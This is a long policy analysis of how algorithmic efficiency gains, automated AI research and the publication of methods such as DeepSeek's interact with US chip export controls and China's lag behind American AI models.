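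Their data cover 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Most are open-weight models from a public leaderboard. Mertens and colleagues estimated each model's training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. They then fitted this equation:

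ln(yᵢ / (1 − yᵢ)) = β₀ + β_c·log₁₀(cᵢ) + δ_t + ν_j + εᵢ

On the left, yᵢ is the score of model i as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses. The logarithm turns it into log-odds, which have no upper limit, so the equation can never predict a score above 100 per cent. The terms on the right are:

- β₀, a constant that sets the starting point.
- β_c·log₁₀(cᵢ), the effect of training compute c. The fitted β_c is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. That would lift a model from 50 to 69 per cent, or from 90 to 95.
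- δ_t, a bonus for every model released in period t, whoever made it. There are three periods, each lasting nine months to a year. This is shared progress.
- ν_j, a bonus for every model from developer j, whenever it came out. This is the company's "secret sauce".
- εᵢ, whatever is left over for that particular model.

To express shared progress as compute, one asks how much extra compute would have raised the score equally. The answer is

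M = 10^(δ_t/β_c)

For the last period, δ_t is 0.69, so M is 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. A developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times the compute to match a model from the last period. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the compute needed fell roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the 2024 estimate.

The 7.5-fold figure is less reliable than it seems. The bonus was already 0.70 in the middle period, so the regression shows no further shared progress after that. For the 122 models from major developers, the same formula gives only 2.2-fold, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. When those models are split by size, the formula gives about 50-fold for the larger half and less than 2-fold for the smaller half.

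### Compute at the frontier, efficiency below it

Mertens and colleagues used the fitted equation to break down the scores of the best models. The top model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30 per cent. The top model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 per cent with an estimated 5,000 times the compute. Compute accounted for 77 per cent of the earlier model's performance and 88 per cent of the later one's, a range the paper rounds to 80–90 per cent.

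The gain between the two models was 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute contributed 2.9, which could explain the whole gain by itself. Shared progress added 0.7 and company technique 0.3. The leftover term subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently by OpenAI's own standards.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the figure relies on an outside estimate that Mertens and colleagues call very uncertain. When they repeated the analysis without the 16 models that depend on such estimates, DeepSeek V3 became the best model of the last period, and compute at the frontier grew about 80-fold instead of 5,000-fold. Compute was still the largest contributor, at 1.5 compared with 0.7 for shared progress.

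Compute explains much less of the variation among ordinary models. Across all 809 models, it accounts for 32 per cent of the differences in performance and company technique for about 14 per cent, while 47 per cent is unexplained. Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for size and date, those at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

The compute needed to reach a given score has also fallen. Google's Flan-UL2 was the first model from a major developer to score at least 15 per cent, and its training took 10²³·¹ FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored slightly higher with 10²¹·⁴ FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. The sixteen-chip cluster would need more than seven months for Flan-UL2's training run and less than five days for Minitron's. Shared progress and company technique contributed about equally to the reduction. Part of the reduction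 is also an accounting effect, because Nvidia made Minitron by shrinking a larger model and retraining it, and the Minitron figure is roughly the compute used for retraining alone.

With small developers included, the reduction in compute is close to 8,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues report this figure without naming the models behind it. It deserves some caution because it depends on the one model, out of hundreds, that used the least compute, and somebody could easily have tuned that model to the test.

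These results explain much of the disagreement among published estimates. A model had passed the 15 per cent mark by January 2023, and the data end in March 2025. Over that period, a 50-fold fall is about 6-fold a year, and an 8,000-fold fall is about 60-fold a year. With the 3.5-fold figure for shared progress, one dataset produces nearly the whole range from 3-fold to 60-fold, depending on what one measures.

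These findings support arguments both for and against chip controls. If the best models owe most of their performance to compute, a country that cannot get enough chips will struggle to match them, even with access to published research. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead in AI without superior access to compute. That favours controls meant to preserve a lead over rivals. But the 50-fold and 8,000-fold reductions make it harder to keep a fixed capability out of reach. Mertens and colleagues also warn that cheaper models make misuse easier, though not necessarily misuse of the most advanced systems.

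These figures are limited evidence for either side. A score of 15 per cent is far below a dangerous level of capability, and compute requirements may fall more slowly for harder tasks. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have since become standard at the frontier. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten reasoning models they had excluded, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

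### How much of the gain comes from publication

The regression cannot show whether "shared progress" came from open publication or "secret sauce" from secrecy. The term δ_t picks up anything that made models better on average in a given period, however it spread. A trick that every large lab discovers and none publishes therefore counts as shared, while the benefit of a published method counts as a company's own if only that company makes good use of it.

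Knowing that a method works is often a large part of what others need to reproduce it. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho gives two examples of how quickly others can reconstruct a method that its developer has not fully published. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Within months of OpenAI releasing its first reasoning model, o1, several other labs had built their own, some with several times less training compute.

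Distillation is even harder to classify. Ho guesses that it can cut the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold. A follower needs access to the stronger model but doesn't need to know how its developer trained it. The regression counts the gain as shared progress if many developers distil from the same few models, but as secret sauce if one company does it especially well. Mertens and colleagues include "teacher models" in secret sauce. Microsoft has one of the highest company effects in the study, with an estimated 60-fold advantage over small developers. Its Phi models are a well-known example of training on text that other models wrote.

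Another weakness of the company term is that it stays the same over the whole period, so the regression attributes any improvement in a lab's private methods to other terms. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which disclose little about their methods, are also too imprecise to show that these companies have any advantage over small developers.

The regression also cannot fully separate compute from methods. A lab with more chips can run more experiments and find better techniques, and some techniques are worth using only in large runs. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the benefit of compute grew over time, as it would if new methods worked better at scale. The estimates suggested that it did, but they were not statistically significant. The regression may therefore attribute to compute some gains that also required new methods.

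At the 6-fold yearly fall among major developers, a 500-fold gap closes in 3.5 years. A rough estimate of how much stopping publication would delay this can assume that shared progress accounts for half of the fall in logarithmic terms, as the comparison of Flan-UL2 and Minitron suggests. If all the shared progress came from publication and governments could stop every paper, the rate would drop to about 2.4-fold a year and the gap would take 6.9 years to close. If publication accounted for only half the shared progress, the gap would close in 4.6 years. The delays would probably be longer, because these figures assume that companies would keep finding their own improvements at the same pace without published work to build on, and the largest labs read the academic literature too.

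## Whether new efficiency methods can be found without much compute

Researchers need chips to find better training methods, because they usually test an idea by training a model with it. If that takes a lot of compute, chip controls also slow the efficiency gains that undermine them. But if a few chips are enough, a country under export controls can keep finding more efficient methods of its own. Three studies from 2025 support different answers, partly because they measure different stages of the work.

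### What 36 innovations cost to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, he added up the FLOP of the training runs reported in the paper that introduced it. In 23 cases, he could also work out the combined speed of the chips.

The amount of compute used to develop these innovations varies enormously. Developing the Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including the variants trained for comparison, on eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words ahead, took nearly 10,000 times as much. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute. Most of these nine reorganise a calculation without changing its result, so nobody had to train a whole model to test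 them.

Barnett then examined how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap on compute. His catalogue gives these figures for caps on total FLOP:

| Cap on FLOP | Innovations blocked, out of 36 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 18 | Grouped-query attention, which reduces the memory a running model needs |
| 10²² | 12 | Tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a model across several chips |
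| 10²³ | 7 | DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts, in which only a few specialised parts of the model work on each word |

A cap of 10²¹ FLOP would still have allowed half the innovations. That is roughly the compute that trained GPT-2, and sixteen H100s would use it up in under two days. Barnett estimates that limiting researchers to eight H100s would also have blocked about half. Of the 23 innovations whose hardware is known, nine clearly needed more than eight H100s. Most of those nine are ways to spread training over many chips, which someone with eight chips would hardly need.

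A lab willing to wait could do more than these caps suggest. Eight H100s running for a year deliver about 10²³ FLOP, enough to run the reported experiments behind any one of 29 innovations. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

His figures understate the compute used, because papers seldom report failed experiments and other teams often ran the later tests at larger scale. But researchers short of chips would probably have found ways to use fewer. The list also leaves out whatever closed companies found and kept secret.

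The compute used to develop an innovation has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took almost no compute. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, so a compute cap that would have done little in the past could slow research then.

Barnett's count gives every innovation equal weight, although some save far more compute than others. If the most valuable ones help only in large training runs, a lab with few chips might discover them using little compute and still gain little from them.

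### Gains that grow with the training run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much compute individual innovations save and whether the saving depends on scale. They first changed the parts of a small Transformer one at a time, such as the rule for adjusting parameters or the way the model tracks word order, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most changes saved less than a third of the compute. Replacing an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer, with a modern Transformer cut the compute 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold cut, so the savings partly overlap.

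That comparison was at a tiny scale, about 10¹⁵ FLOP. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens brings the total gain to about 76-fold. The 3-fold yearly estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and fitted the standard loss formula to each type, with the irreducible part of the error set at 1.9:

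L = 1.9 + A·C^−α

The exponent α came out at 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers, which means Transformers improve faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how many times more compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with C FLOP:

f(C) = k·C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ k·C^0.39

With k constant, ten times the compute makes the Transformer's advantage about 2.4 times as large, so the Transformer is a scale-dependent innovation. When the researchers put 2017-style components back into a modern Transformer, α barely changed, so the later refinements save a similar proportion of compute at any size.

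They found one other gain that grows with scale, which came from changing how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model. DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed in 2022 that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the 2020 advice wasted little compute in small training runs, but more as runs grew.

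Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers improves efficiency 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The first two gains depend on scale, and together they account for 88 per cent of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years.

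The 352-fold figure is uncertain because it comes from extending the curves to runs tens of thousands of times larger than any in the experiments. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. LSTMs might also do better with more tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers. Still, the two scale-dependent innovations account for most of the gain in all of these variations.

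Gundlach and colleagues' share could even be too low, because they assume that mixture of experts saves compute 2-fold at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a 7-fold saving at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20-fold at 10²⁰. The two estimates differ in size, but in both studies the saving grows with compute.

Better data may help small developers more than large ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with combinations of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, while better methods cut it only 3.7-fold. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room for lower-quality text.

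A fixed limit on training runs is more effective because efficiency gains are larger in larger runs. Working from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought estimates that efficiency at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP doubled about every 13 months, rather than every seven. At that pace, the owner of sixteen H100s in the earlier example would wait 9.7 years instead of 5.7. But sixteen H100s deliver 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year, more than ten times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at 3,360-fold. The owner would therefore benefit from nearly all the progress they measured and miss only whatever extra gains appear in still larger runs.

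### Experiments at two model sizes

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large training runs. It estimates from earlier papers that the Transformer cuts the compute needed 20- to 50-fold and that mixture of experts cuts it 7- to 11-fold. It classes both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods it reviewed each cut compute less than 2-fold.

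To test the division, they trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The table shows how many times less compute each method needed than the standard model. A number below 1 means the method needed more.

| Method | Class | 50 million | 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, which keeps signals inside the network at a steady scale | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
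| Rotary embeddings, which encode word order | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, which moves less data around the chip | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which compares fewer pairs of words | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The compute-dependent methods hurt the smaller model and had almost no net effect on the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that chip controls may slow the biggest advances but cannot stop progress from compute-independent methods.

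There is little evidence on compute-dependent methods. Critics of an early version of the study pointed out that it tested only one such method, multi-query attention. The revised version tests two. The experiments did not compare the Transformer with an older design or include mixture of experts, although these have the largest estimated gains. Multi-query attention is also a poor test case, because its main purpose is to make a finished model run faster. When it was first tested, it cut the time to produce each token from 46 microseconds to 3.8, a gain that would not be measured by an experiment on training efficiency.

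Some of the results fit the theory badly. The combined gain from the "independent" methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. With sparse attention, the larger model reached a lower error than the standard version did in the same number of steps, which should have counted as a gain by the paper's own definition. The experiments show that some methods help small models, but they provide little evidence about which methods need large ones.

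### Inventing, validating and using a method

Josephson (2025), one of Sanderson's co-authors, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Barnett's figures suggest, however, that inventing the Transformer took less compute than most of the innovations on his list. Yet the Transformer is Gundlach and colleagues' main example of a method that brings the largest gains in large runs. A lab can invent a method on a few chips but need many more to confirm that it works at full scale, and then gain from it in proportion to the size of its cluster.

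Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, has gone through all these stages. It came from a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model as fast as possible on eight H100s. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half in less than two years. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two frontier-scale models, later adopted Muon. The contest could not have shown that Muon would work in models thousands of times larger, and METR warns that many tricks found on such small models may not work at that scale.

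Large labs test ideas in stages. In a 2025 interview that Sanderson and colleagues quote, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described picking out ideas that work at small scale, trying them at medium scale and moving those that still work into larger experiments. A lab with more chips can try more ideas at every stage, so it has an advantage even in finding methods that work on small models.

The better researchers can predict the results of large runs from small ones, the less compute they need to validate a new method. Josephson reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that they can extrapolate and that progress has not slowed even though fewer labs can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments at leading labs now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is a modest number for a country that export controls have left with tens of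 thousands of chips, but someone with sixteen chips could not run such experiments.

### What publication saves the reader

When a lab publishes a method that it has already tested at scale, others get the result without having to run the experiments that found it. The reported experiments behind all 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need more than seven years to repeat them, not counting unreported failed experiments. The Chinchilla study alone used 10²³ FLOP, but applying its main result only requires choosing a different model size and amount of data.

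Readers of a published method may still have to do some testing themselves. Barnett's list includes fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text. American researchers used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP on the original study, and DeepSeek later used 8.6 × 10²² to validate the method for itself. But DeepSeek did not have to search for the idea, and it could limit its tests to a method that had already worked elsewhere.

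Chip controls therefore slow a rival's own discoveries much more than its use of other people's. As long as leading labs publish, a rival can save its scarce chips for validation and training. If those labs stopped publishing, it would have to use more of its chips for research, and the same export rule would slow it more. The rival could still invent methods at small scale, as the Transformer and Muon show, but it would have to use its own compute to find out which small-scale successes are worth scaling up.

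### AI systems that do research

AI agents can now run many of these experiments themselves, so researchers' time is less of a limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model rewrites code so that it trains a small AI model faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

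Some improvements found on small models carry over to larger ones. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to the training code for a small language model. Latent Space reported that about 20 of them also worked in a model with twice as many layers, where they cut training time by 11 per cent. According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy has written that groups of agents could tune small models and promote the best ideas "to increasingly larger scales".

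Other results do not transfer so well. Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, and they worked on it for a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents far outperformed two human researchers, but their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The research was on safety rather than efficiency, but it shows the same gap between success in a small experiment and success at full scale.

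Automated research also takes a good deal of compute. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that made about 10,000 training runs in a version of the contest that produced Muon. The agents used about 14,000 H200-hours and reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. *Autoresearch for data* (Drugov, Niklaus and colleagues, August 2026) describes an agent that was given 11,000 H100-hours to find the best data mixture for a two-billion-parameter model. Sixteen chips could do either project in four to five weeks, so a limit at that level would still allow a lot of small-scale automated research.

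Post-training research can cost less. The agents in *Athanor* (2026) did it from start to finish for about $12,000, using only public data. Their clearest limitation was a lack of diverse ideas. Prime Intellect's agents had a similar problem. They were good at tuning and combining known methods, but failed to improve on the baseline when the team allowed only new ideas. Stronger models have come out since that test in the spring.

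If agents become better at having ideas, the number of experiments a lab can run will matter more, and so will its chips. That would help the countries and companies with the largest clusters. Anthropic already describes large-scale research progress as mostly a matter of tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a lab can run and how fast. Publication would help those with fewer chips, since an agent can read every new paper and test its method the same day. To keep improving, Prime Intellect's agents needed the records that human contestants were publishing, and they built their best entries largely from the methods in those records.

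## What happened in China under chip controls

China is the one large country that has had to build advanced AI under chip controls while researchers elsewhere kept publishing. This makes it the closest thing to a real test of the combined policy, but an imperfect one, because the United States changed its rules almost every year and Chinese companies found ways around them. Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be now without the controls.

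### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rule covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia then designed the H800 for the Chinese market. It calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly, which matters because the chips in a large training run constantly share results. Chinese companies could buy it legally for about seven months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia followed with a weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, to make it harder for China to produce its own comparable chips.

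Policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. The Trump administration also restricted Nvidia's H20 chip that year, then allowed sales to resume. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened controls further in January 2026. Officials would now review applications to send China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of normally refusing them. As one condition, a seller's shipments of a product to China may not exceed half its shipments to American customers. The regulations therefore include a relative goal, allowing China more chips as long as America has a larger supply.

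Chinese companies rented chips they could not import. The rules on shipping chips did not stop a company in Beijing from using a data centre in Malaysia over the internet. On 16 November 2026, BIS filed a rule whose stated purpose was to prevent companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). It took effect three days later.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such compute have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and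 Brazil, where officials think buyers are especially likely to pass the chips on.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 has nearly 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s.

### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released the language model V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. It published the weights of both, along with papers that explained its methods in unusual detail. A week after R1 came out, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day because investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many chips.

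V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses about 37 billion for each word. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the earlier formula for training compute, counting only the parameters in use, that comes to

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A conventional model of the same size would have taken 18 times as much, though it would probably also have been somewhat better.

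DeepSeek also compressed the model's attention mechanism. A language model normally stores two long lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token, so that it can look back at the text. V3 compresses them into one much shorter list and reconstructs what it needs from that. DeepSeek reported that this and related changes cut the stored data in the previous version, V2, by 93 per cent compared with an older DeepSeek model. The saving helps mostly when people use the model, because each chip can serve more of them at once.

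Low-precision arithmetic saves compute during training. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which a chip can process about twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones. Rounding errors can ruin such a run, so the engineers scaled small blocks of numbers separately and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. In their smaller tests, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of a 16-bit run's. The engineers also rewrote the software so that chips could calculate while exchanging data, which partly made up for the H800's slow links.

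R1 added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. For each problem, DeepSeek had the model write a group of answers and gave each a reward r, for example 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it was not. It then calculated how much better each answer was than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

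If one answer in four is correct, it scores about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, and training makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. Unlike most earlier methods, this one doesn't need a second large model to estimate how good an answer should be. A trial version called R1-Zero learned to reason without worked examples, and its score on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from 16 to 71 per cent.

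DeepSeek also used R1 to write about 800,000 training examples and trained smaller models on them. One with 32 billion parameters scored 73 per cent on the same contest, while a model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47. At least at that size, learning from a stronger model worked better and took less computing power than repeating the reinforcement learning.

### What 2.788 million GPU-hours leaves out

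The V3 paper reports that training took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours. Pre-training took 2.664 million, teaching the model to handle long texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the run would have taken less than two months. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour, it would have cost $5.6 million.

Many reports compared this figure with the billions that American companies spend on AI, but it covers only one successful training run. The paper states that it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, data and the price of the chips. DeepSeek later put R1's additional training at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000, which excludes the cost of building V3.

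The number is still useful for judging chip rules because it shows what it takes to repeat a known recipe. The sixteen H100s in the earlier example would need about 20 years for V3's final run. A company that rented 760 H100s, about the most a foreign data centre can provide before the November 2026 rule applies, could do it in roughly five months. A limit that keeps Chinese companies far from today's frontier therefore still allows them to train the model that alarmed Washington in January 2025.

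Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many models and put their test results on a single scale, on which 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
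| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

R1 matched Grok 3 with little more than a hundredth of the compute. This comparison makes R1 look more efficient than it was, because R1 reasons at length before it answers and xAI used its chips extravagantly. A better comparison is between the two Chinese models. Moonshot, a company in Beijing, used about as much compute as DeepSeek had ten months earlier and scored 6 points more, which is an example of the performance effect. The estimates exclude the compute used to build any stronger model whose outputs the developers may have used.

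### Who reused the methods

Other Chinese companies were the first to adopt DeepSeek's work. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used almost the same design, with compressed attention and more experts. The French company Mistral later used a very similar architecture for its Large 3 model. R1's reinforcement learning method spread even faster. The American company Hugging Face began an open reproduction within days, and Alibaba and Nvidia used the method in their own models.

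DeepSeek had itself borrowed many methods, including fill-in-the-middle training. Google researchers did much of the early work on mixture of experts in language models, and Meta had published multi-token prediction only months before V3. Moonshot likewise borrowed the Muon optimizer. American research helped these labs, but after 2024 much of the most useful published work on efficiency came from China. An American rule against publishing efficiency methods would not have covered V3 or R1.

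### Whether efficiency makes controls matter more or less

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, responded to R1 in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. In his view, better models are so valuable that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the savings on a better model, so whoever has more chips still has an advantage.

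Amodei also thought V3 was less surprising than it looked. He judged that it nearly matched American models seven to ten months older. He estimated that training costs fall 4-fold a year, so a model that arrives that much later should need a third to a half of the compute. Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, not billions. He thought R1 had caught up quickly because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and even the leaders had spent little on it. He expected chips to matter again once the leaders spent hundreds of millions.

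He expected that AI surpassing almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. This assumes that China could not steal a finished model. Even with a stolen model, China would need many chips to run it at scale, so controls would still have some effect.

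Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued the opposite. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* summarises the position that tighter controls speed up China's progress towards making its own chips and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American ones. Others add that scarcity leads Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods.

The evidence for that last claim is mixed. DeepSeek's software for overlapping calculation and communication was plainly a response to the H800. But every lab wants cheaper training, and compressed attention or mixture of experts would have been useful with any chip. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ban helped the company. Beijing was also spending heavily on self-reliance in chips years before 2022. The controls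 gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from domestic chipmakers, but also denied those chipmakers the machines and memory they needed.

Both men had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap Chinese models compete with them. Nvidia sells chips, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes how much effort Huang put into keeping what it calls a "massively lucrative" market in China. Their arguments can still be right, and they are partly compatible, because access to chips can determine who leads in 2027 even if the controls produce a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2035.

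### How far behind Chinese models are

From 2023 to late 2025, every model at the frontier was American. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and measured how long ago a publicly available closed model had first matched an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads in open models. R1 had been 130 days behind at its release.

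A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The comparison also leaves out models that American companies have not released. In eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, warned that the real gap may be widening for this reason. Outsiders cannot check his claim, and his company would benefit if Beijing worried more about compute.

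The lag is longer in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's study for Epoch AI, reports a lag of six to seven months in October. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and found it "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open one when it came out.

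Forecasts of China's lag have changed with each new model. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. By then, the United States had restricted rented chips and American companies had made their models harder to copy. Both changes are reasons to expect a longer lag, but they are too recent to have affected existing models.

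### Rhodium's scenarios for 2027 and 2030

Rhodium Group, a research firm, compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad, under two scenarios. In the first, the US government makes a deal and lets Chinese companies rent chips through the large American cloud providers. In the second, it enforces the controls on rented and smuggled chips and stops licensing the H200 for China.

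| American compute as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Without strict enforcement, the second scenario's gap in 2027 would be 6-fold rather than 12-fold. By 2030, the gap depends on Chinese factories as well as on American policy. The United States would have a 5-fold advantage under strict enforcement if the factories do well, or after a deal if they do badly. Rhodium thinks Washington will probably combine some enforcement with some dealmaking, partly because Washington fears retaliation.

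The earlier formula for delay converts these multiples into time. If required compute falls 3-fold a year, doubling the gap from 6-fold to 12-fold delays China by about eight more months. If it falls 10-fold a year, the added delay is less than four months. Added to a three-month lag, these delays would give a total of seven to eleven months, in line with the November forecasts.

The same formula fits the present badly. A 6-fold shortage should put China about 20 months behind if required compute falls 3-fold a year, and nine months behind if it falls 10-fold. For the lag to be four months, required compute would have to fall more than 200-fold a year, which is faster than any serious estimate. National totals are a crude guide to single training runs, since American companies use many of their chips to serve customers. Still, Chinese developers seem to be doing better than their compute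 and the normal pace of efficiency gains would allow.

### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

Part of the explanation is that Chinese companies had more chips than the rules were meant to allow. DeepSeek bought its H800s while they were legal, so V3 is weak evidence of how well the stricter rules that followed worked. Others obtained banned chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. The US Commerce and Justice departments have been investigating whether it diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, and Rhodium Group reports that the Commerce Department blacklisted the company and six others in the region later that month.

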